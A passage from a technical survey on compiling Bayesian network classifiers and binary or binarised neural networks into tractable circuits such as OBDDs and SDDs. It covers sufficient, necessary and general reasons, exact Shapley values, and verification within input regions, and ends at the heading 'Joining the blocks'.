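Suppose the compiler has fixed the features on the class's side of an edge to the values u, and v stands for any values of the features on the other side. If the separator contains neither the class nor a feature, the joint probability of a class y and a complete instance splits into

$$\Pr(y, u, v) = \sum_s \Pr(y, u, s)\,\Pr(v \mid s),$$

where s runs over the separator's values. The lead of class yᵢ over a rival yⱼ is therefore

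$$\sum_s \Delta_s \Pr(v \mid s), \quad \text{where } \Delta_s = \Pr(y_i, u, s) - \Pr(y_j, u, s).$$

The probabilities Pr(v | s) are never negative. If no Δₛ is positive, yᵢ cannot overtake yⱼ whatever the unread features are, and the compiler can skip all of them. If every Δₛ is positive against every rival, yᵢ has already won. (An exact tie counts as a loss for both classes in this test, so ties need a separate rule.)

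For a yes/no class with threshold T, one can replace the rival's probability with T·Pr(u, s). The inflammation classifier from the section on latent trees, with its threshold of 0.60, then has these differences once the symptom is known:

| Symptom | With inflammation | Without inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.103 | −0.033 |
| no | −0.003 | −0.167 |

Both numbers are negative for a patient without the symptom, so the compiler records a no without considering either blood test. For a patient with the symptom, the signs differ, so the compiler has to continue.

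With three or more classes, the same rival must be ahead for every separator value. Suppose a patient's probabilities for three diseases are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 if some hidden condition is present, and 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 if it is absent. The second disease loses in both cases, but to different rivals. If the remaining tests make the hidden condition 50% likely, the probabilities become 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the second disease wins.

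A case can already be decided even when the signs differ. In the small network, if E is negative and F is positive, the answer is yes whatever D is, although the two differences across the separator B are 0.282 and −0.037. The 2019 compiler's ratio test detects that this case is decided, but the sign test does not.

Some features can never help the sign test. Before the compiler reads any features in the small network, the differences for the four combinations of B and C are 0.25, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.25. D depends on the class only through B, so a positive D multiplies the first two differences by 0.5 and the last two by 0.2, which leaves all four signs the same. The same holds for E and F, which depend on the class only through B and C. The compiler must therefore evaluate all eight instances of this network.

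### Building the circuit

The compiler handles one class at a time and collects the instances outside it. It starts at a cluster that contains the class variable and does the following at each cluster it reaches:

1. Apply the sign test to the features fixed so far. If the class has lost, return "true", because every completion is outside the class. If it has won, return "false".
2. At a cluster with children, go through every setting of the features below the left child. For each one, update the probabilities and run the whole procedure on the right child. Join the setting and the returned circuit with an and-gate.
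3. At an end cluster, go through the settings of its own features and keep those for which some other class wins.
4. Join everything collected with an or-gate and return the result.

The probability of each left-hand setting given the separator does not depend on the features fixed earlier, so the compiler computes it once and reuses it. The compiler writes out the settings of each left branch in full, as the 2019 compiler does for its blocks, and applies the sign test only between one left branch and the next.

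For the class "A positive" in the small network, the compiler goes through D first. If D is positive, the instances outside the class are those with E but not F. If D is negative, they are those with E. The result is

(D ∧ E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (¬D ∧ E).

The or-gate's inputs share D and E, but each and-gate's inputs come from separate branches of the tree and share no features. Negation therefore produces an OR-decomposable circuit, the form that gives complete reasons in linear time:

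(¬D ∨ ¬E ∨ F) ∧ (D ∨ ¬E).

This circuit describes the class itself and makes the same decisions as the three-node OBDD in the previous section. If the compiler had collected the instances inside the class, negation would have produced a circuit for the opposite class.

This compiler is faster than the 2019 one and can handle more than two classes. Its output format is only a small advantage, because an OBDD can also be converted efficiently into an OR-decomposable circuit of equal size.

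### What the time bound guarantees

Zhang and Darwiche prove that compilation takes O(n exp w) time for a network of n variables. The compilation width w is the largest of three numbers:

- the width of the jointree
- for any cluster on the path that starts at the root and always goes right, the number of features outside the part of the tree below it, plus the number of variables in the cluster
- for any left child on that path, the number of features below it, plus the width of that branch

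The numbers for the right-hand path bound the computation needed for the recursion. The procedure reaches a cluster at most once for each setting of the features outside, and each visit takes time exponential in the size of the cluster. The numbers for the left children bound the computation needed to write out those children's settings.

A brute-force method would run probabilistic inference separately for every instance. Its exponent is the jointree width plus the number of features, and w is never larger than that. In the small network, both are 5. On three networks from the 2019 experiments, with all leaves as features, the difference is considerable:

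| Network | Features | Jointree width | Average w | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 16 | 9 | 17.1 | 25 |
| cpcs54 | 13 | 14 | 18.1 | 27 |
| Andes | 22 | 18 | 27.7 | 40 |

With yes/no variables, the gap of 12.3 for Andes corresponds to a factor of about 5,000.

However, w is larger than the number of features in all three networks, so the bound does not rule out examining every instance. In the worst case, the sign test never succeeds and the compiler examines them all. Even then, it does not repeat the full inference for each instance.

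This guarantee is weak for naive Bayes. Every separator in its jointree contains the class, so the sign test never applies, and the procedure goes through all 2ⁿ instances of n yes/no features. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm needs only on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, so it remains the better choice. For less regular networks, the speed depends on how often the sign test decides a case early, which only experiments can show.

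### Results against the 2019 compiler

Zhang and Darwiche compared the compilers on 554 problems from the five networks that Shih had used:

| Network | Variables | Features used | Class variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 76 | 16 | 33 |
| cpcs54 | 54 | 13 | 12 |
| Andes | 223 | 19 | 86 |
| Andes | 223 | 22 | 86 |
| tcc4e | 98 | 27 | 16 |
| tcc4e | 98 | 30 | 15 |
| emdec6g | 168 | 29 | 29 |

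Each row provides two problems per class variable, one with a threshold of 0.5 and one with a threshold equal to the average probability of the class over all instances. The average usually splits the instances more evenly, which makes the benchmark harder than the 2019 experiments.

With a limit of four hours per problem, the new compiler solved 492 problems and the 2019 compiler solved 166. The programming language is unlikely to explain the gap, because the new compiler is written in Python and the old one in Java, which is normally faster.

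The totals probably understate the difference between the two compilers on large networks. Ninety of the problems come from win95pts and cpcs54, which the 2019 compiler handled in about a minute at most in Shih's tests. If both compilers solved all ninety, the new one solved 402 of the other 464 problems and the old one solved 76.

Zhang and Darwiche also report times and circuit sizes for the four Andes classifiers from 2019, identified here by the abbreviations of their class variables:

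| Class variable | 2019 compiler | New compiler | Speed-up | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 976 times | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 812 times | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 14 times | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 105 times | 2,107 | 1,725 |

(They count 22 features for these classifiers, while Shih's table lists 24.) Three of the older times exceed the four-hour limit, and all four match the range that Shih published, so these times probably come from the 2019 experiments. In that case, newer hardware may explain part of the speed-up, though hardly a factor of 800.

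The speed-up varies widely. MDA took 65 times as long as CNBG, although both have 4,194,304 instances and MDA's circuit is only slightly larger. This is probably because the sign test settled far fewer cases early for MDA. All the circuits are small. CNBG's circuit uses 2,453 nodes to describe a class of 1,719,892 instances.

All 554 benchmark problems have a yes/no class because the 2019 compiler accepts no other kind, so they provide no evidence about speed with more classes. A classifier with ten classes needs ten compilations to get all its class formulas, and it is not known how often the sign test would succeed against nine other classes.

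### A diagnosis with three possible answers

Zhang and Darwiche illustrate the multi-class case with a small network for diagnosing a disease of type 0, 1 or 2. Two unobserved conditions link the disease to the features, which are a CT scan (positive or negative), heart rate and blood pressure (each low, normal or high). There are 18 possible instances.

One patient has high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate, and the classifier diagnoses type 2. Writing BP for blood pressure, HR for heart rate and CT for a positive scan, the complete reason is

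(BP = high) ∧ [(HR = normal) ∨ CT].

This condition guarantees type 2, but it is narrower than it needs to be. It can refer only to the patient's own values, and several patients with other values get the same diagnosis for much the same reasons. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, therefore allow any condition on a feature that is true of the instance, such as "heart rate is normal or high". The weakest formula built from such conditions that still implies the decision is the general reason. For this patient, it is

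(BP = low or high) ∧ [(HR = normal or high) ∨ (CT ∧ BP = high)].

It covers nine of the 18 instances, while the complete reason covers four.

This improvement is not possible with yes/no features. If an applicant has work experience, the only informative condition they meet on that feature is "has work experience", since everyone meets the condition "has it or lacks it". With three values, a condition can also exclude one value and allow the other two.

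Ji and Darwiche compute the general reason with what they call a selection operator. For each value x in the instance, it replaces the class formula Δ with

$$(\Delta \mid x) \wedge \Delta,$$

where Δ | x is the formula with that feature fixed to x. The instances that remain are those that stay in the class when any of their features change to the patient's values. An instance remains in the complete reason only if it stays in the class however one changes the features on which it differs from the patient.

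A second patient, identical except for having low blood pressure, is also type 2. The general reason covers him because he would still be type 2 if his blood pressure were high, but the complete reason does not because normal blood pressure would change his diagnosis.

Both kinds of reason can be computed in linear time on an OR-decomposable circuit. A literal in such a circuit is a set of allowed values for one feature. If the patient's value is not in the set, both methods replace the literal with "false". If it is, the method for the general reason keeps the whole set, while the method for the complete reason keeps only the patient's value. Shrinking the sets in the general reason above to high blood pressure and normal heart rate gives the complete reason again.

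The loss of detail is greatest for numerical features divided into ranges. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a decision tree that uses age and body mass index (BMI). For a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, the complete reason is an age of at least 40 and a BMI from 27 to just under 30, which merely restates the ranges the patient falls into. The general reason is more useful:

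(age ≥ 18 ∧ BMI ≥ 27) ∨ (age ≥ 40 ∧ BMI ≥ 25).

### General sufficient and necessary reasons

For the patient with high blood pressure, the ordinary reasons and their general versions are:

| | Ordinary | General |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | BP high and HR normal | BP low or high, and HR normal or high |
| Sufficient | BP high and CT positive | BP high and CT positive |
| Necessary | BP high | BP low or high |
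| Necessary | CT positive or HR normal | CT positive, or HR normal or high |

The general sufficient reason based on blood pressure and heart rate covers eight instances. Its ordinary version covers two.

Ji and Darwiche prove that every way of breaking a general necessary reason changes the decision, whereas breaking an ordinary one is only guaranteed to change it for at least one choice of new values. If our patient's blood pressure dropped from high to low, that would break "BP high", but the diagnosis would still be type 2. Only a normal blood pressure breaks "BP low or high", and that does change the diagnosis. Similarly, a negative scan changes the diagnosis when combined with a low heart rate, but not with a high one.

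General reasons can also distinguish classifiers that ordinary reasons cannot. Ji and Darwiche describe two classifiers that both judge a patient, Susan, to be susceptible to a disease. Susan is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. Both decisions have the same two ordinary sufficient reasons, her age with her blood type and her age with her weight. The general reasons show that one classifier would also accept blood type B in place of A, while the other would accept type O, and also a normal weight.

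Both kinds of general reason include only conditions with a minimal set of features. The general reason for type 2 also implies "BP high, or HR normal or high", but Ji and Darwiche's definition excludes this condition because a change in blood pressure alone can change the diagnosis. If the patient's blood pressure and heart rate were both low, she would no longer be type 2, although neither change is enough by itself. Because of the exclusion, no general necessary reason in the table includes this pair of changes, so the list does not cover every minimal change of values.

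### Why not type 0?

A doctor may want to know why the diagnosis is type 2 rather than type 0. The necessary reasons for type 2 do not explain this, because breaking them can lead to either of the other types. The patient would be type 1 if her blood pressure were normal, and type 0 if her scan were negative and her heart rate low.

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) proposed merging all the classes except the one in question. If types 1 and 2 become a single class, "not type 0", an instance can leave it only by becoming type 0. Darwiche gives the example of a bank that can offer an applicant a large loan, offer a small loan or decline the application. For an applicant who was offered a small loan, an ordinary necessary reason might suggest a change that gets the application declined. Merging "small loan" with "declined" ensures that every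 suggested change leads to a large loan.

The formula for "not type 0" is the disjunction of the formulas for types 1 and 2. Joining their two circuits with an or-gate would usually break OR-decomposability, because both circuits test the same features. Zhang and Darwiche instead run their compiler with the outcomes reversed, so that it collects the instances in type 0. They then negate the result.

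For the patient with high blood pressure, the general reason for "not type 0" consists of three conditions, all of which are also general necessary reasons:

| Condition | Changes that break it |
|---|---|
| CT positive, or HR normal or high | CT negative and HR low |
| BP high, or HR normal or high | HR low and BP low or normal |
| BP low or high, or CT positive | BP normal and CT negative |

Heart rate and blood pressure can each break their condition in two ways, so the table contains four altered sets of test results, all of which lead to type 0. One is the low heart rate with low blood pressure that was missing from the reasons for type 2. Each of the four changes two results, whereas changing only blood pressure, to normal, is enough for type 1.

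## Neural networks with binary activations: joining neuron circuits into one

A feedforward neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. If the network's inputs are 0 or 1 and every neuron has a step activation, every neuron's output is also 0 or 1. Each neuron is then a linear classifier that Chan and Darwiche's algorithm or the integer-weight method can compile. To compile the whole network, Choi, Shi and colleagues proposed compiling each neuron separately and then joining the circuits in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (2019). Shi and colleagues developed the method further a year later.

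### Real weights and two-valued weights

In a binary neural network, the inputs and activations have two values, but the weights can be any real numbers. In a binarised neural network, the weights are also restricted to two values, usually −1 and +1. According to *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), networks with such restrictions need considerably more neurons than ordinary ones to reach an acceptable accuracy.

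Shih describes a binarised neuron as three steps: a weighted sum plus a bias, batch normalisation (which shifts and rescales the sum using statistics from training), and a final step that keeps only the sign. Normalisation only moves the threshold, or reverses the comparison if the scale is negative. With inputs of −1 and +1, the neuron therefore counts the inputs that have the same sign as their weights, and outputs +1 if there are at least R of them. For a neuron with n inputs, bias b and no normalisation, R is (n − b)/2, rounded up.

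Counting is easy to compile because the smallest OBDD for "at least R out of n" has R(n − R + 1) test nodes. The earlier example neuron, A + B − C ≥ 1, outputs 1 if at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, so it needs 2 × 2 = 4 nodes. With 256 inputs and R = 128, the number is 16,512. A neuron with real weights can need exponentially many nodes, so compiling a binary network can fail at a single neuron. In a binarised network, compilation can fail only when the neuron circuits are joined.

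Writing 0 instead of −1 turns a binarised network into a binary one with weights of −2 and +2 and adjusted thresholds. Shi and colleagues' compiler therefore works on both kinds. The Shapley-value compiler and the width bound later in this section rely on counting, so they work only for binarised networks.

Binary networks are hard to train with gradient-based methods because the gradient of a step activation is zero almost everywhere. Shi and colleagues train with smooth sigmoid activations and then replace them with steps. The compiled network can therefore make different decisions from the trained one, as it can when weights are rounded.

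### Rebuilding exclusive-or from three neurons

Exclusive-or is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. No single neuron can compute it, but a network with two hidden neurons can:

- H₁ outputs 1 if A + B ≥ 1.
- H₂ outputs 1 if A + B ≥ 2.
- The output neuron outputs 1 if H₁ − H₂ ≥ 1.

Compiled separately, the three neurons are A ∨ B, A ∧ B and H₁ ∧ ¬H₂. Connecting them as in the network gives

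(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B).

This circuit is correct but not tractable. Both hidden neurons take A and B as inputs, so both inputs of the and-gate depend on the same variables and the circuit is not decomposable. The usual way of counting, which multiplies the shares of instances for which each input is true, therefore gives the wrong answer. Each share is 3/4, so the product is 9/16, but the correct share is 1/2. Checking each input separately also fails to show whether a formula can be true, because H₂ and ¬H₁ can each be true but never together. Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so larger networks have this problem throughout.

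The second stage therefore rebuilds the circuit as an SDD. As *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains, an SDD node branches on several variables at once and groups their assignments together. It has the form

$$(g_1 \wedge h_1) \vee \dots \vee (g_k \wedge h_k),$$

where the g's depend on one set of variables and the h's on another, and exactly one g is true for any instance. A binary tree with the variables at its leaves, called a vtree, determines how each node divides the variables. All the SDDs in the compilation use the same vtree, so their branches line up when the compiler joins them.

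With two variables, the only division is A on one side and B on the other. The compiler starts from the inputs and works up:

1. H₁ becomes (A ∧ true) ∨ (¬A ∧ B).
2. H₂ becomes (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ false).
3. Negating H₂ means negating its right-hand parts, which gives (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ true).
4. To join H₁ and ¬H₂ by "and", the compiler pairs each branch of one with each branch of the other. The two A branches give A ∧ ¬B, and the two ¬A branches give ¬A ∧ B. The mixed pairs would need both A and ¬A, so they disappear.

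The result is (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B). The inputs to each and-gate share no variables, and the inputs to the or-gate are never both true, so counting now gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

The same method works for larger networks. A node in a later neuron's OBDD tests the output of an earlier neuron H and continues to μ if H is true or ν if it is false, so the node represents (H ∧ μ) ∨ (¬H ∧ ν). Given SDDs for H, μ and ν, the compiler computes this with one negation and three joins. The whole network therefore needs only about three joins per node in the neurons' OBDDs.

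### Why fast joins can still take exponential time

Joining two SDDs with s and t nodes takes time proportional to s × t, since every branch of one may have to be combined with every branch of the other. The result can be about that large, and it is the input to the next join. Joining twenty circuits of ten nodes each could therefore produce 10²⁰ nodes, although each join takes time polynomial in the size of its inputs. In practice, many pairs of branches contradict each other or lead to the same formula, which keeps the results much smaller. Shi and colleagues point out that a sequence of joins may still take exponential time. They also note that the time bound for a single join allows the result to be uncompressed, with several branches leading to the same formula.

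*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives a construction showing that a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth. It starts from a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals to be true. Counting the instances that satisfy all the clauses is #P-hard. Each clause becomes a hidden neuron that takes the clause's three variables as input and outputs 1 if at least one has the required value. The output neuron outputs 1 only if all the hidden neurons do, so the network accepts exactly the instances that satisfy every clause.

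Each hidden neuron's OBDD has only three test nodes, and the output neuron's has one test node per clause, so all the difficulty is in joining them. As in the hardness proof for linear classifiers, if all the joins together took polynomial time, this counting problem could be solved in polynomial time.

The proof fully covers binary networks but has a gap for binarised ones. It leaves out some connections, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, but Marzouk and colleagues' own definition allows only weights of −1 and +1. The proof would need a further argument to cover networks in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer.

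The largest network that Shi and colleagues report compiling over its whole input space takes 256 black-and-white pixels as input. Its SDD has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges and covers 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷. The network could be compiled even with exact real weights, probably because it is convolutional and each neuron takes input from only a small patch. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to compile, and the number of neurons that share the same inputs seems to matter more.

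Compilation may again be unnecessary if only one sufficient reason is needed. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* translates a network's behaviour into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for such reasons directly. Shi and colleagues accept that solver-based methods scale further, but counting generally needs a stronger method. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) gives a reason to count the inputs that fool a trained network. Some almost always exist, so learning that there is at least one may be uninformative.

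### Exact Shapley values for a housing classifier

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, use a different method, designed for binarised networks. They translate the whole network into a list of clauses, convert the clauses into an SDD, and turn the SDD into a deterministic and decomposable circuit. Arenas and colleagues' algorithm then computes Shapley values on this circuit.

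The translation builds a table of formulas for each neuron. The entry in row k and column t is true if at least t of the first k inputs match their weights:

$$c_{k,t} = c_{k-1,t} \vee (\ell_k \wedge c_{k-1,t-1}).$$

Here ℓₖ is the k-th input if its weight is +1 and the negated input if its weight is −1. The last entry describes the neuron. In later layers, the inputs are formulas from the previous layer, so the formulas nest and can grow exponentially. Bertossi and León use a SAT solver to simplify the formulas as they build them.

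Their small example shows how much this can help. It has three inputs and three hidden neurons:

- H₁: at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃
- H₂: at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃
- H₃: at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃
- Output: at least two of H₁, H₂ and ¬H₃

H₂ and ¬H₃ are the same condition, so together they always outvote H₁. The whole network says only that no more than one input is positive. After simplification, the long nested formula shrinks to three clauses:

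(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

An older translation, which Narodytska and colleagues developed to verify such networks, keeps the formulas short by adding variables. Bertossi and León avoid these added variables because the Shapley algorithm needs a circuit over the original features alone. Removing the added variables afterwards could make two inputs of an or-gate true at once, and the algorithm would then no longer work.

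The method was tested on the California Housing Prices dataset, which describes 20,640 blocks of houses from the 1990 census. The network predicts whether a block's median house value is above average. It has 13 yes/no inputs, one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron. Five inputs encode the block's location relative to the sea, and the other eight each record whether a quantity, such as median income, is above average.

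The translation produced 2,391 clauses and took 1.3 hours. Turning them into the final circuit, which has 18,671 nodes, took less than a second. Bertossi and León then computed all 13 Shapley values for each of 100 blocks. Computing them from the definition, with the network treated as a black box, took 7.7 hours. The algorithm on the circuit gave the same values in 4.2 minutes. That is about 110 times faster, and the time saved makes up for the compilation time after about 17 blocks.

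This comparison overstates the circuit's advantage. Thirteen yes/no inputs allow only 8,192 instances, fewer than the circuit has nodes, although part of the circuit's size comes from rewriting it into the form that the Shapley algorithm requires. The black-box method had already stored the network's answer for every instance. Averaging that table over one feature at a time gives φ(S) for all 8,192 sets of features, with about 53,000 averages per block. A computer can do this in well under a second, while the black-box method took 277 seconds per block. A circuit becomes necessary when a network has too many inputs for such a table, and the experiment doesn't include a network of that size.

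The theoretical guarantee doesn't help here either. Converting clauses into an SDD takes time exponential in the tree-width of the graph that links variables appearing in the same clause. The tree-width was 12, the highest possible for 13 variables.

Bertossi and León treat all 8,192 instances as equally likely, but a block has only one location, so only 5 of the 32 combinations of the location features can occur. About 84% of the instances they average over describe blocks that cannot exist, so the values may be misleading about real blocks.

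### Why width matters more than depth

Marzouk and colleagues conclude that a binarised network's width (the number of neurons in a layer) affects how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values more than its depth (the number of layers) does.

Suppose we read the network's inputs in a fixed order and keep a counter for each neuron in the first hidden layer. Each counter records how many inputs have matched its neuron's weights so far, up to a maximum of R. After the last input, the counters show which of these neurons output +1, and the rest of the network depends only on their outputs. Two partial instances with the same counters therefore lead to the same decisions. With W neurons, there are at most (R + 1)ᵂ combinations of counters after each input.

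For the exclusive-or network, the counters for H₁ and H₂ are (0, 0) or (1, 1) after input A. After input B, they are (0, 0) if neither input is 1, (1, 1) if exactly one is, and (1, 2) if both are. The network outputs 1 only when the counters end at (1, 1).

Deeper networks take only slightly more computation to compile, because one can run the remaining layers once for each of the 2ᵂ possible outputs of the first hidden layer and store the results. With this construction, the later layers can be any width as long as the first hidden layer is narrow.

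Marzouk and colleagues use the counters to build a tensor train, a chain of small arrays with one array per input, and compute the Shapley values from it. The counters also define an OBDD, which has one node for each combination of counter values that can occur after each input. Fast counting and computing complete reasons are therefore also possible for a narrow binarised network.

One advantage of the tensor train is that it can also represent the distribution of the inputs, which allows some dependence between features. It can easily represent, for instance, a distribution in which exactly one of the five location features is positive, so the method could avoid the impossible blocks in the housing example.

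The paper's abstract describes the computation as efficiently tractable once the width is fixed, but the theorem behind this is weaker than it sounds. For every fixed width, the time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but the exponent grows with the width. Take a network with 100 inputs and R = 50 for every neuron in the first hidden layer:

| Neurons in the first hidden layer | Combinations of counters after each input, at most |
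|---|---|
| 3 | 132,651 |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |

The time becomes manageable for moderately wide networks only if R is small too. With R = 2, ten neurons have at most 59,049 combinations. Marzouk and colleagues call this condition sparsity, although it limits the neurons' thresholds rather than the number of connections. A neuron that outputs +1 for about half of all instances has an R equal to about half its number of inputs, so a small R normally has to come from training. According to Marzouk and colleagues, Jia and Rinard have constrained R in this way to make networks easier to verify.

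The claim that shallow networks stay hard rests on the construction with one hidden neuron per clause. If all instances are equally likely, the Shapley values of an accepted instance add up to 1 minus the share of instances that the network accepts. Computing these values therefore gives the number of accepted instances, which is #P-hard to compute for these networks even though they have a single hidden layer. This hardness doesn't contradict the result for fixed width, because the hidden layer grows with the number of clauses. R is only 1 for each hidden neuron, so small thresholds alone don't make the problem tractable. The gap in the proof for fully connected binarised networks remains.

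The bound is useful only when the inputs far outnumber the neurons that read them. In the housing network, 13 neurons read 13 inputs. If R is about 7 for each neuron, the bound allows 8¹³, or about 550 billion, combinations of counters, although the network has only 8,192 instances.

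## Binarised networks within a limited input region: learning the diagram and encoding blocks

Fully connected binarised networks soon become too large to compile over all possible inputs. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compiled a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, using 153 million nodes. Their compiler did not finish within eight hours on a network with 64 inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, even with 39 parallel workers. When they restricted the inputs to images within five pixel flips of a given one, the same network took about a second.

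The input region usually contains every instance that differs from a chosen instance in at most r features. The number of differing features is called the Hamming distance.

### What a reason guarantees inside a region

Within a region, a sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision for every instance in the region that shares them. For the admitted applicant with all four features, the empty set is a sufficient reason if the region allows one change, because no single change reverses the decision. If the region allows two changes, her sufficient reasons are WG, WFE and FEG, the same three as for the whole input space.

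A reason that guarantees the decision in one region also guarantees it in any smaller region inside it, but not necessarily in a larger one. Shih gives an example with black-and-white images of 256 pixels. For one handwritten 0, he found a reason of four pixels when up to five pixels may change, and a reason of twelve when up to six may change. The four-pixel reason covers about 8.3 billion images, or 92% of its region, so every misclassified image in that region must change at least one of those four pixels. But about 7 × 10⁷⁵ images share the four pixels, and nearly all of them lie outside the region, where the reason guarantees nothing. When up to three pixels may change, the reason is empty because the network classifies every image in the region as a 0. This is good evidence of robustness, but it doesn't explain why the network classifies the original image as a 0.

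Existing algorithms can compute these reasons. If f is the decision function and S is a formula that is true exactly inside the region, the sufficient reasons for a yes within the region are the ordinary sufficient reasons of ¬S ∨ f.

### Learning the diagram from counterexamples

Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, build an OBDD for a region by guessing a diagram and correcting it. They adapt Dana Angluin's method for learning finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a limited number of states. The learner uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the network's output on one input. An equivalence query checks whether the current diagram agrees with the network throughout the region and, if not, returns an input on which they differ.

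Shih illustrates one round with a machine that should accept a string of 0s and 1s if the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner has found three states so far, and it sorts strings into them by asking membership queries:

- State A: the target function rejects the string, and also rejects it with a 1 added.
- State B: the function rejects the string but accepts it with a 1 added.
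- State C: the function accepts the string.

The empty string and the string 1 both belong in state A, so the current machine starts in A, never leaves it and rejects everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 1101, which contains three 1s. The learner now goes through this string and compares the machine's state with the state that the membership queries give:

| Read so far | Machine's state | State according to the queries |
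|---|---|---|
| nothing | A | A |
| 1 | A | A |
| 11 | A | B |

The mismatch appears after the second 1. Adding a 1 to the empty string leads to A, while adding a 1 to the string 1 leads to B, so the empty string and 1 cannot share a state. A new test, which appends 11 to each string, separates them because the function rejects 11 but accepts 111. Once the learner has split A in two, the machine has one state for each remainder, and the next equivalence query finds no counterexample.

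In an OBDD, the states are nodes and the strings are partial instances. Chan and Darwiche's naive Bayes compiler creates branches and merges those it can prove equivalent. The learner instead starts with everything merged and separates partial instances only when a counterexample requires it, so its working diagram never has more nodes than the final one.

A SAT solver answers the equivalence queries. The learner translates the network into clauses with an output variable O, using an exact encoding from *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018). It translates the current diagram into five clauses per node, with an output variable R, and adds clauses that describe the region. The solver then looks for an input in the region for which O and R differ. If none exists, the diagram matches the network on every input in the region.

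### What the learner could compile

Shih trained two networks to tell 0 from 8 in the USPS digits. The fully connected one reads images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, has five hidden neurons and is 94% accurate. The other is convolutional, takes the full 16 × 16 images and is 97% accurate. Besides a 0 and an 8, Shih used a drawing of a smile, which belongs to neither class. These are the largest regions that the learner finished within its limit of one hour:

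| Network | Image | Flips | Images in the region | OBDD nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 7 | 704 million | 2,202 | 2,166 |
| Fully connected | 8 | 7 | 704 million | 2,431 | 3,168 |
| Fully connected | smile | 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 3,336 |
| Convolutional | 0 | 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 | 450 |
| Convolutional | 8 | 6 | 378 billion | 3,345 | 3,486 |
| Convolutional | smile | 5 | 9 billion | 3,269 | 1,661 |

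The regions differ in size by a factor of more than 500,000, yet every run took between 0.3 and 1.3 seconds per node. The learner needs one equivalence query for each node of the final diagram, and each query is a SAT problem. It also needs 6N² + N log m membership queries for N nodes and m features, or about 35 million for the diagram with 2,431 nodes. Each membership query takes little computation, but Shih found that they also become a bottleneck as the diagram grows.

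The smile was harder than either digit, perhaps because the networks behave less regularly around an image unlike their training data. For the fully connected network, the learner spent almost an hour on a region of 679,121 images, although running such a small network on every one of them would probably take seconds. Running a network on all 378 billion images within six flips of a digit would be far less practical, and there the diagram gives exact counts. In these regions, the convolutional network mislabels 20,413,779 images around the 0 (0.005%) and 181,664,350 around the 8 (0.05%).

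If learning is interrupted, the unfinished diagram is of little use for explanation. Until an equivalence query succeeds, the diagram may disagree with the network anywhere in the region, with no bound on how often. Shih therefore starts with a small region and enlarges it step by step, using each finished diagram as the first guess for the next region. If time runs out, the last finished diagram is still exact for its own region, but it is not guaranteed to be correct outside it.

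### Each neuron as a count

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, use the network's structure instead of learning from its answers. A binarised neuron outputs 1 if at least k of its n inputs agree with their weights. With bias b, and batch normalisation with mean μ, standard deviation σ, positive scale α and shift γ, the required count is

$$k = \left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n + \mu - b - \frac{\gamma\sigma}{\alpha}\right) \right\rceil.$$

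If α is negative, it counts disagreements instead. A condition of the form "at least k of these n literals are true" is a cardinality constraint. For example, if a neuron outputs +1 when −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2.7 ≥ 0, then k is 0.15 rounded up to 1. With inputs written as 0 and 1, the neuron's condition becomes the constraint ¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

The constraint can be compiled by reading the inputs in order and keeping two tallies, a for agreements and d for disagreements. When a reaches k, the answer is yes. When d reaches n − k + 1, too few inputs remain to reach k, so the answer is no. Test nodes are therefore needed only for a from 0 to k − 1 and d from 0 to n − k, which gives the k(n − k + 1) test nodes stated in the previous section. For k below n, this is O((n − k)k). Each node tests input number a + d + 1 and has two branches, one that adds 1 to a and one that adds 1 to d. Building the grid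 of nodes from its last row upwards takes constant time per node.

The region is also a cardinality constraint, because an n-pixel image lies within r flips of the given image if at least n − r of its pixels match those of the given image. The region's OBDD therefore has (n − r)(r + 1) test nodes, which is 3,900 for 784 pixels and four flips.

The output layer can also handle more than two classes. It picks the class with the highest score, so the encoder compares each class with every other one. An input with the same weight for both classes cancels out, and counting the remaining inputs gives another cardinality constraint. A network with ten classes needs 90 of these constraints. The result is one OBDD per class.

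### Joining the blocks

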